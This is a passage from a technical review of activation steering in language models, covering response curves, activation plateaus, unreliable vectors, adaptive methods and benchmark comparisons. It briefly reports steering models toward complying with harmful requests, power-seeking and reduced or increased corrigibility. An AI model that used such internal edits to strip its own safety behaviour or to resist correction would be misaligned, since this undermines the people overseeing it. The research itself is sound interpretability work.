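With made-up values of $b=-6$, $a=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $r=0.5$, steering at a strength of 2 alone gives log-odds of −2 and a probability of 0.12, as do sixteen examples alone. Together they give +2 and a probability of 0.88. The number of examples needed for even odds falls from 36 without steering to 16 at a strength of 1 and 4 at a strength of 2. Two influences that each seem harmless can jointly move the model across the steep part of the sigmoid, so the formula predicts sudden shifts in behaviour without requiring any discontinuity inside the model.

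The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths the researchers left out of the fit. Its predictions of the number of examples at the crossing point correlated at 0.97 with the observed numbers. This is good evidence for intensity as scaling over the strengths tested, at least in how the average output responds.

Two choices in the study limit how far the result generalizes. The researchers concentrated on strengths where the response was monotonic (−3 to 3 for some personas, −1.5 to 1.5 for others). Steering stopped working as described beyond those ranges, so the good fit can't be used to predict what happens there. They also fitted averages over many questions, which the formula fits better than it does the raw data. An average can follow a smooth curve while the responses to individual questions jump at different strengths or move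 in opposite directions.

Whole answers can respond more abruptly than single tokens do. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that weak boosts to sparse-autoencoder features had hardly any effect, while strong ones produced nonsense. Near the threshold between the two, answers tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, with few in between. This may be because, under the additive formula, once the model has written a few derailed words, they become part of the context and count as further evidence for more of the same, though the paper did not test this.

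### Plateaus around natural activations

Weak steering sometimes has almost no effect inside the network, and sigmoids and saturation do not explain this either. In 2024 Stefan Heimersheim, then at Apollo Research, rotated activation vectors from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions without changing their length. The output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When the starting point was an artificial vector with realistic statistics, the output began to change immediately. Heimersheim called the flat regions around natural vectors *activation plateaus*.

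The contrast between natural and artificial starting points is the main evidence here, because the flatness alone is weak evidence. Heimersheim's plots show the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For small pushes, it grows with the square of the push even in a linear code, as the loss does in the theory of steering strength. A second finding was that turning towards another text's activation vector leaves the plateau sooner than turning in a random direction. This finding is now less certain, because Heimersheim later wrote that the choice of random directions might explain much of the difference.

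Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) retested this with better controls in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They built difference-of-means directions for concepts such as wealth, gender, and human and programming languages. They then turned the activation vector in an early layer towards each direction and measured how far the vector in the second-to-last layer moved. Unlike the KL divergence, this distance does not have to start out flat as the angle grows. In Gemma 2 9B, the wealth and gender directions had a larger effect than random ones at every angle for most prompts.

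In a related test on Qwen3, steering along a direction from English to Mandarin began to change the output at roughly the angle where the internal response became nonzero. About 80 per cent of the output tokens were Mandarin at around 20 degrees. The edge of a plateau therefore seems to matter for steering in practice, at least for this concept.

The main experiment compares a push along one concept's direction with a push split between two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the response to a push $u$ as

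$$R(u) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot u|^{p}\Big),$$

where the $f_i$ are directions of length one, the weights $w_i$ measure how sensitive the network is to each, and $F$ turns the sum into a response. If $p = 2$ and the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture leaves the plateau after the same distance as either pure direction. If $p$ is larger, the mixture has to go further, because the network responds specially to the pure directions.

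Across six models, $p$ was about 2.3 for the concept directions, somewhat lower but still above 2 for sparse-autoencoder directions, and close to 2 for random ones. By the formula, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions must go $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as far as either one alone. That is only 5 per cent further at $p=2.3$, compared with 41 per cent if each direction had an independent threshold. The preference is consistent but small. The researchers think it would be larger along the network's true features, and in a toy network with known features, $p$ did fall towards 2 as they turned the directions away from those features. They also acknowledge that the plateaus may reflect a general robustness unrelated to individual features.

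### How error correction creates a threshold

The proposed reason for plateaus is interference between features in superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) argues that a network that computes with more features than it has neurons must correct the errors this interference causes, so small changes to its activations should have a nonlinear effect. It calls the plateaus in GPT-2 weak evidence for this kind of error correction.

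Suppose that a feature is stored as 0 when absent and 1 when present, and that interference typically shifts the reading by 0.16. A later layer could clean up the reading $x$ with two neurons:

$$g(x) = 2\big[\max(0,\,x-0.25) - \max(0,\,x-0.75)\big].$$

Readings of 0.25 or less become 0, and readings of 0.75 or more become 1. This removes interference of 0.16 and restores a present feature's reading from 0.84 to 1.

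If we steer a text that lacks the feature, the cleaned-up value is 0 at a strength of 0.2, 0.5 at 0.5, and 1 at both 0.8 and 3. As strength increases, the value stays at 0, rises steeply, and then levels off at 1. The later layer only removes differences that are probably noise. The feature still has its own direction and a single meaning. No other property appears at any strength, whereas in a range code some intermediate strength would have to produce one.

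Averaging over many texts can also hide a threshold of this kind. If texts start at different values along the direction, they cross 0.25 at different strengths, so the mean rises smoothly. The plateaus and the smooth persona curves could therefore both be correct.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a steering vector's effect varied greatly from one question to the next, and that a substantial share of questions moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. Steering therefore does not add the same amount to the log-odds of every input, because then no input could move against the average. The behaviours that were easy or hard to steer were largely the same in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat.

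Joschka Braun's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* investigated why steering is unreliable in the Llama model, using 36 sets of two-choice questions. Steering shifted the model away from the intended behaviour on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3 per cent for the most steerable behaviour to 50 per cent for the least.

A linear code can also cause steering to move some inputs the wrong way. Tan and colleagues found that part of the problem was a preference for particular answer tokens. Suppose a steering vector mixes two linear features, adding 1 to the log-odds of the intended behaviour and 1.5 to the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". The vector then raises the log-odds of the intended answer by 2.5 when that answer is "Yes" and lowers them by 0.5 when it is "No". If the two kinds of question are equally common, half of them move the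 wrong way, but the average effect is still +1.

Besides agreement between the individual difference vectors, Braun found a second property of the training examples that predicts reliability. This is how well the examples separate along the steering direction, which Braun measured by

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the examples with and without the behaviour, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ their standard deviations. The lengths of the difference vectors had a similar relative spread for easy and hard behaviours. Braun therefore blames disagreement about direction, and the thesis gives no sign that magnitude is the problem.

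Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search to 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They defined steerability as the slope of the log-odds against steering strength. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of examples. It correlated with steerability at 0.76, which accounts for a little under 60 per cent of the variance in steerability.

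*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a much weaker predictor of steerability for sparse-autoencoder features. The density of other features' directions around a feature's own direction had a correlation with steerability of about 0.2 to 0.3 in absolute value at two layers of a small model. How often features were active together did not reliably predict steerability.

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) trace the trouble to the layers after the steering vector is added. They measured how sharply the loss curves along each direction in which the vector can change. The part of the vector that lies along the 15 most sharply curved directions made up only 1 to 5 per cent of its squared length, or 10 to 22 per cent of its length. If the later layers amplify this part ten times as much as the rest, it can outweigh the rest. Removing it barely changed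 the vector's direction but improved the generated text in all 25 conditions they tested.

When Azizi and colleagues steered with the high-curvature part alone, they counted between 53 and 100 per cent of inputs as going the wrong way. They attribute this to effects that vary erratically between inputs, but such effects should push about half the inputs each way, so rates near 100 per cent suggest a consistent effect. The count may also be too high, because it includes every input for which the intended token is less probable than its opposite under steering, even if the opposite was already more probable and steering narrowed the gap.

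High curvature also doesn't have to mean that the representation is curved. Their formula splits the curvature into two terms. The first comes from the way probabilities depend on scores and would be there even if all the later layers were linear. The second comes from nonlinearity in the later layers. They say the first term usually dominates, in which case the high-curvature directions are mainly the ones to which the output is most sensitive.

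### What a failure says about storage

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a straight direction is a poor approximation to how the model represents a behaviour. If so, researchers could find where the linear representation hypothesis fails by listing the behaviours that resist steering. There is not much evidence for this idea, though it is attractive because steering experiments take little compute.

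The strongest objection comes from an artificial dataset in which Bhattarai and Alhanai made every feature linear by construction. They computed difference-of-means vectors and compared them with the true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.91 with how well the vector recovered that direction, and only weakly with how many other features were active. This ratio, which predicts steering failures in real models, can therefore be low even when storage is perfectly linear, because the difference-of-means method has found the wrong direction. They did not test steering on the artificial dataset, so the link to steering failures is an inference.

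Another of Braun's results fits this explanation. Braun derived vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. Some pairs of vectors had a cosine of only 0.07, yet all seven kinds steered about equally well on average. If two such vectors each have a cosine of $c$ with the true direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is $c^2$, so 0.07 implies a $c$ of about 0.26. Each unit of steering would then raise the intended feature by 0.26 and add 0.97 in unrelated directions. Such a vector would work on average but misfire often, even without any curvature.

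Braun reports that linear classifiers separated the two groups of examples even for behaviours that steer badly, but tested them on the same 1,000 vectors used for training. A fair test needs new examples, because in 4,096 dimensions a weighted sum can split 1,000 vectors in almost any way, even if the labels are random.

Some prompts fail because they start at low log-odds. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failed prompts into types. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90 per cent of failures, the prompt's activation vector had a negative projection on the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model does not encode the concept for that prompt. But if steering at a strength of 6 raises the log-odds by 6, a prompt that starts at −4 reaches a probability of 0.88, while one that starts at −8 reaches only 0.12. The second prompt counts as a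 failure at that strength, although its log-odds rose by the same amount.

Successful steering is also a poor test of whether a vector stores information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied vectors that make a model carry out a task, in 12 tasks and six models. Some worked more than 90 per cent of the time, yet projecting them onto the vocabulary gave an incoherent set of words. In five of ten such cases, a small nonlinear probe could read the task from the vector, and in the other five none of the decoders succeeded. A vector can evidently trigger a computation in later layers without containing a readable description of the result.

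Braun's idea holds in some cases. On the weekday circle, no fixed vector can move each day to the next, and in the puzzle classifier, the difference-of-means vector for "country" is zero. We can identify these as failures of linearity because we know the geometry. Where the geometry is unknown, the first thing to try is a better vector, which was all Haider and colleagues needed for the "World" label.

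### Response shapes and what can cause them

A feature with its own direction and a single meaning can give all of the following responses.

| Response as strength increases | How linear storage can produce it |
|---|---|
| The probability rises along an S-shaped curve | Each unit adds the same amount to the log-odds |
| The effect levels off | Normalisation limits how much of the vector can point along the steering direction |
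| Nothing happens, then the output changes abruptly | A later layer removes small values as noise, or the most probable answer switches when the log-odds cross zero |
| A word or answer becomes more likely, then less | Another answer gains faster, or normalisation shrinks the content that supported the first |
| The output ignores the prompt or turns into nonsense | The original content has faded from the normalised vector |
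| Some inputs move the wrong way | The steering vector contains a second feature, such as a preference for "Yes" |

Later layers can compute almost any function of a linear code, so no output curve rules out linear storage by itself. Linear storage with a single meaning stops being a reasonable explanation for the responses below if they occur at values found in ordinary text, with the rest of the normalised vector held steady, and if ordinary texts show the same pattern at the same positions:

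- A property appears at intermediate values and disappears at higher ones, relative to its own absence, as "country" does along the food axis.
- Two unrelated properties each appear in an interval of their own, and each loses ground to a fixed alternative outside it.
- The same push adds a property to one text and removes it from another, depending only on where each text starts along the direction.
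- A stronger push moves an item to a different place in a sequence, as in an onion representation.

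## Steering that adapts to the current activation

Additive steering makes the same edit to every activation vector. Many newer methods let the edit depend on the vector itself:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \Delta(h).$$

Ordinary steering adds the same vector, $\Delta(h) = \alpha v$, to every activation $h$. Range masking, rotations that preserve a vector's length, and manifold steering let the edit depend on $h$. If an adaptive edit works much better than a fixed one, some assumption behind the fixed vector was wrong, for at least three possible reasons. The right amount may differ between inputs, the right direction may differ between inputs, or the concept may lie on a curve, so that the direction has to change during a single edit.

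### Why the right amount varies in a linear code

Suppose a model stores a concept linearly along a direction $W_c$ of length one, perpendicular to its other features, and we want to bring the concept's value to a target $t$. The current value is $W_c \cdot h$, so the correct edit is

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + (t - W_c\cdot h)\,W_c.$$

If the target activation is 5, a text that starts at 0 needs a push of 5, and a text that starts at 4 needs a push of 1. A fixed push of 3 moves them to 3 and 7, so both miss the target. Adapting the strength to each text can therefore work better than any fixed strength, even when the model stores the feature perfectly linearly.

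Several methods set the steering strength by a simple rule. *Adaptive Activation Steering*, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes it, steers more strongly when a probe gives the concept a lower score. Another method compares the model's predictions with and without a strong test intervention, and steers weakly where the intervention changes little. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength to a fixed fraction of the vector's length, which accounts for differences in length between layers and models but does not depend on how the model stores the concept.

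### Learning the strength from the activation

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* proposes a method, CLAS, that learns the strength at each layer:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + (c\cdot h + b)\,d.$$

The direction $d$, which comes from a probe, and the model's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the vector $c$ and the constant $b$ so that the model predicts a few example completions. The ideal linear edit above is the special case where $c=-W_c$, $b=t$, and $d=W_c$.

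The study tested 11 tasks, including step-by-step maths, translation, positive sentiment and complying with harmful requests. The prompts did not mention the task, and training used only ten completions per task. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage.

| Strength | Direction | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the activation | from a probe | 58.9 | 83.6 | 88.0 | 86.5 |
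| Fixed, chosen by search | from a probe | 51.3 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 65.1 |
| Fixed at each layer, trained like CLAS | from a probe | 36.1 | 54.0 | 50.8 | 54.3 |
| Learned from the activation | random | 46.5 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 72.4 |
| Fixed, chosen by search | random | 22.9 | 24.7 | 35.6 | 32.0 |

The third row is the closest control, because it uses the same directions, examples and training objective as CLAS and lacks only $c$. Making steering depend on the activation clearly helps, but adaptivity alone isn't enough, since another method that used a probe to decide when to steer did about as well as a fixed strength.

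The results with random directions make the gain hard to interpret. Rewriting the edit as

$$(I + d\,c^{\top})\,h + b\,d$$

shows that it reads a value along $c$ and writes it along $d$, at every layer. That amounts to a small change to the network's weights, and training can use it to create signals that later layers respond to, even if $d$ has no connection with the concept. Random directions were competitive on six tasks, and those six include the four where CLAS gained most over a fixed strength: avoiding repetition (35 points), maths (34), translation (22) and factual questions (21). On sentiment and elaborate vocabulary, where the direction mattered much more, a fixed strength did about as well as CLAS. The largest gains are therefore poor evidence that the model had a concept direction and needed only a better amount.

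In a more informative test with structured output, the model had to return an exact copy of a document and two edited versions, the first with negative sentiment and the second with positive sentiment. CLAS succeeded using one direction per layer. No fixed steering strength could, because the two edited versions need steering of opposite sign. A linear sentiment feature would produce the same result.

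CLAS does not always harm other abilities less than steering with a fixed strength. Steering the 70-billion-parameter Llama to refuse toxic requests lowered its average accuracy over all 11 tasks by 30 points with CLAS and by 8 with a fixed strength. Maths steering lowered it by 6 points with CLAS and by 14 with a fixed strength.

### Pushing some tokens more than others

An instruction in the prompt also changes the model's activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this by running the same response with and without an instruction such as one to be sycophantic, and subtracting the activation vectors. The difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others. They imitated it with

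$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \max(0,\; w\cdot h + b)\,z,$$

where $z$ is a learned direction. They also trained fixed vectors with the same objective, so their results separate the benefit of training from the benefit of adaptive strength.

The table shows how strongly responses expressed three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate) on a scale from 0 to 100. Each method's strength was set so that its responses were as coherent as those from prompting.

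| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer, fixed strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer, strength set per token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, fixed strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, strength set per token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
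| Instruction in the prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Setting the steering strength separately for each token at one layer adds 9 to 25 points. Using fixed vectors at every layer adds 35 to 41 points, and adapting the strength as well then makes little difference. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model redistributes the effect of a constant vector to the right tokens in later layers. They found that fixed vectors at all layers produced activations fairly close to those from prompting.

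Adaptive strength mattered more for instructions about format, such as dividing an answer into sections. With a single-layer edit, a fixed vector barely improved on no steering in three of four models, while per-token strength reached 55 to 66 per cent accuracy. A linear feature could plausibly show the same advantage, since many format rules apply only at certain points in a response. With edits at all layers, the advantage shrank, and in one model it reversed. In Gemma 2 9B, adaptive strength raised accuracy from 50 to 72 per cent but lowered coherence from 94 to 82.

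For some of these instructions, training barely brought the activations closer to those from prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte infer that one direction per layer cannot reproduce the prompt's effect in these cases. This suggests that adjusting the amount of steering is not enough, but several linear features would explain the result as well as a curved one would.

### Reshaping the activation with a matrix

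An earlier method multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, called a *conceptor*, instead of adding a vector. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, recorded activation vectors while a model performed a task from examples, and used them as the rows of a matrix $X$. The edit is

$$h \;\rightarrow\; \beta C h, \qquad C = R\,(R + a^{-2}I)^{-1}, \qquad R = \frac{X^{\top}X}{n}.$$

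Here $n$ is the number of vectors, $\beta$ sets the strength, and $a$ controls how selective the conceptor matrix is. Along a direction where the recorded vectors have an average squared size of $\lambda$, the matrix keeps the fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+a^{-2})$, so it keeps most of what is prominent during the task and shrinks the rest. With $a=0.1$, the value that worked best, it keeps 90 per cent where $\lambda=900$ and 20 per cent where $\lambda=25$.

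This method did much better than addition in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The table shows per cent accuracy on four word tasks, using the best settings for each method.

| Task | Addition | Addition, mean-centred | Conceptor | Conceptor, mean-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5 | 31.2 | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| Country to capital | 32.0 | 63.9 | 81.6 | 85.3 |
| English to French | 18.9 | 34.3 | 59.0 | 61.3 |
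| Present to past tense | 69.7 | 83.3 | 91.6 | 91.9 |

Conceptors also beat additive steering in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. But the additive vector was the plain average of the task's activations, not a difference between two groups. Subtracting a general average from it (mean-centring) closed between a third and two thirds of the gap on these tasks, so much of the conceptors' advantage came from the poor additive vector.

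The rest doesn't require a curved representation. Even in a linear code, the matrix can weaken competing features that addition would leave in place. It may also weaken features the model needs for other tasks. Postmus and Abreu left the effect on general ability for later work.

### When the direction changes

*IDEEA* (2026) groups activation vectors with and without a concept into clusters, pairs the clusters, and steers each new input along the direction for its nearest cluster. Steering this way could be necessary even if the model encodes concepts linearly, because a label such as "power-seeking" may cover wanting money in one question and resisting shutdown in another, and each could have its own fixed direction.

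Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, let the edit follow a curve. They use kernel PCA, which in effect adds products of a vector's entries as extra coordinates and then finds the directions of greatest variation. A straight line in the new space can correspond to a curve among the original activations. If $\phi$ maps an activation into that space and $\phi^{-1}$ maps it approximately back, the edit is

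$$h \;\rightarrow\; \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h)+\alpha z\big) + \big[h - \phi^{-1}(\phi(h))\big].$$

The vector $z$ is the normalised difference between the two groups' averages in the new space. The term in square brackets adds back what the mapping lost.

They compared this with a difference-of-means vector in two small models. The first four rows show the rise in the probability of the target answer to multiple-choice questions, in percentage points. The other rows show the rise in a judge's score (out of 100) for open-ended text.

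| Target | Phi-3.5-mini: straight | Phi-3.5-mini: curved | Llama 3.2 1B: straight | Llama 3.2 1B: curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
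| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

The curved edit did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons and worse in 5. Both scores measure only the target behaviour, not fluency or general ability. In Phi, the straight vector had little effect on multiple-choice answers but worked well on open-ended text. Poor vectors for the multiple-choice behaviours could therefore explain the corrigibility result.

Raval and colleagues also found that the curved edit in Llama varied in both size and direction from one activation to another, and that vectors computed for separate clusters pointed away from the overall average. However, they illustrate this with corrigibility, where the curved edit did worse than the straight one in that model.

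For self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, the curved edit tended to be larger when an activation was further from its paired example with the behaviour, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.54. For corrigibility, the correlation was −0.42. The curved edit beat the straight one on the three behaviours where its size increased with this distance, so some of its gain may come from better-sized edits.

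Two controls would separate the explanations. The first would apply the straight vector but match the curved edit's size for each token, which tests the effect of size alone. The second would also use the curved edit's initial direction for each token, but keep that direction fixed throughout the edit. Only a benefit that neither control reproduces would be evidence for a curve.

The paper's direct evidence for curvature is weaker than it looks. Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress the activations into a few coordinates, then divided the shortest distance through the learned space by the straight-line distance between the coordinates. They treat ratios far from 1 as evidence against linearity, but an autoencoder that multiplies its coordinates by three to rebuild the activations would give a ratio of 3 even in a flat space. Their tests on artificial data are more convincing.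 On spheres of known curvature, the curved edit stayed closer to the data than the straight one when curvature was high.

### Finding a better fixed vector

A nonlinear method can also produce an ordinary steering vector. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used *recursive feature machines*, which train a nonlinear predictor $f$ to detect a concept and measure which changes in the activation affect its prediction most. They compute

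$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top},$$

use $M$ to refit the predictor, and repeat. The concept vector is the direction along which $M$ is largest. The edit adds a fixed multiple of that vector at each layer, so it remains additive.

This distinction would matter for the puzzle classifier's range code. On the food axis, a predictor for "country" slopes upwards on one side of the centre and downwards on the other. The two slopes would cancel in an average, but they contribute equally to $M$ because a vector and its negative have the same outer product. The method could therefore find an axis that a difference of means would miss. Adding a fixed vector along that axis would still move some texts into the "country" bands and others out.

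*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) tests the same family of methods on 512 concepts, including fears, moods, personas and types of expert. The earlier method, which took every training vector from the same marker token near the end of the prompt, steered Llama 3.1 8B successfully towards 49 per cent of them. Taking each layer's vectors from the token that attended most to the phrase describing the concept raised success to 78 per cent. Replacing yes/no training labels with the amount of that attention raised it above 90 per cent, and the full method reached about 95 per cent.

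Choosing layers contributed little in this model, where steering worked best when applied at every layer. The choice of token was decisive for some concepts. For fears, using a different token raised the success rate from 10 to 75 per cent. Every edit was still a fixed vector times a fixed strength. About half the concepts had seemed not to respond to linear steering, but nearly all of them did once the researchers found better vectors.

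### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering to prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 models. A judge scores each response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero. The table combines the *AxBench* scores with later ones from Heyman and Vandeputte. The single-layer methods use vectors from layer 20.

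| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Vector trained to imitate prompting, one layer, fixed strength | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| The same, strength set per token | 0.367 | 0.900 |
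| Vectors trained to imitate prompting, all layers, fixed strength | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| The same, strength set per token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made responses follow the instruction less well. Difference-of-means vectors were among the best at detecting concepts but steered poorly. In the 9B model, training the vector nearly tripled the steering score, while setting its strength separately for each token made no difference. With edits at all layers, adaptive strength modestly improved steering in both models and put it ahead of prompting.

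Sparse autoencoders also steered better with better choices of feature and strength. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled their score in the 9B model by selecting features for their effect on the output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. It chooses a separate strength for each feature but does not adapt that strength to the current activation.

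A wider comparison in October 2026 again favoured prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the two Gemma models and measured side effects on knowledge, maths, safety and bias. Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had greater side effects overall. In the 2B model, Heyman and Vandeputte's adaptive method, applied at all layers, raised the concept score by 1.31, compared with 0.96 for prompting. It lowered relevance to the instruction by 0.48 and fluency by 0.07, while prompting lowered them by 0.11 and 0.01.

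More elaborate edits were not consistently better in that test. One method, which learns a flow through activation space, raised the concept score by 1.06 but lowered relevance by 0.67, and kept only 43 per cent of its overall gain on prompts in other languages. Two versions of another method, which follows the slope of a learned nonlinear function, improved the overall score by less than 0.1, while the plain difference of means improved it by more.
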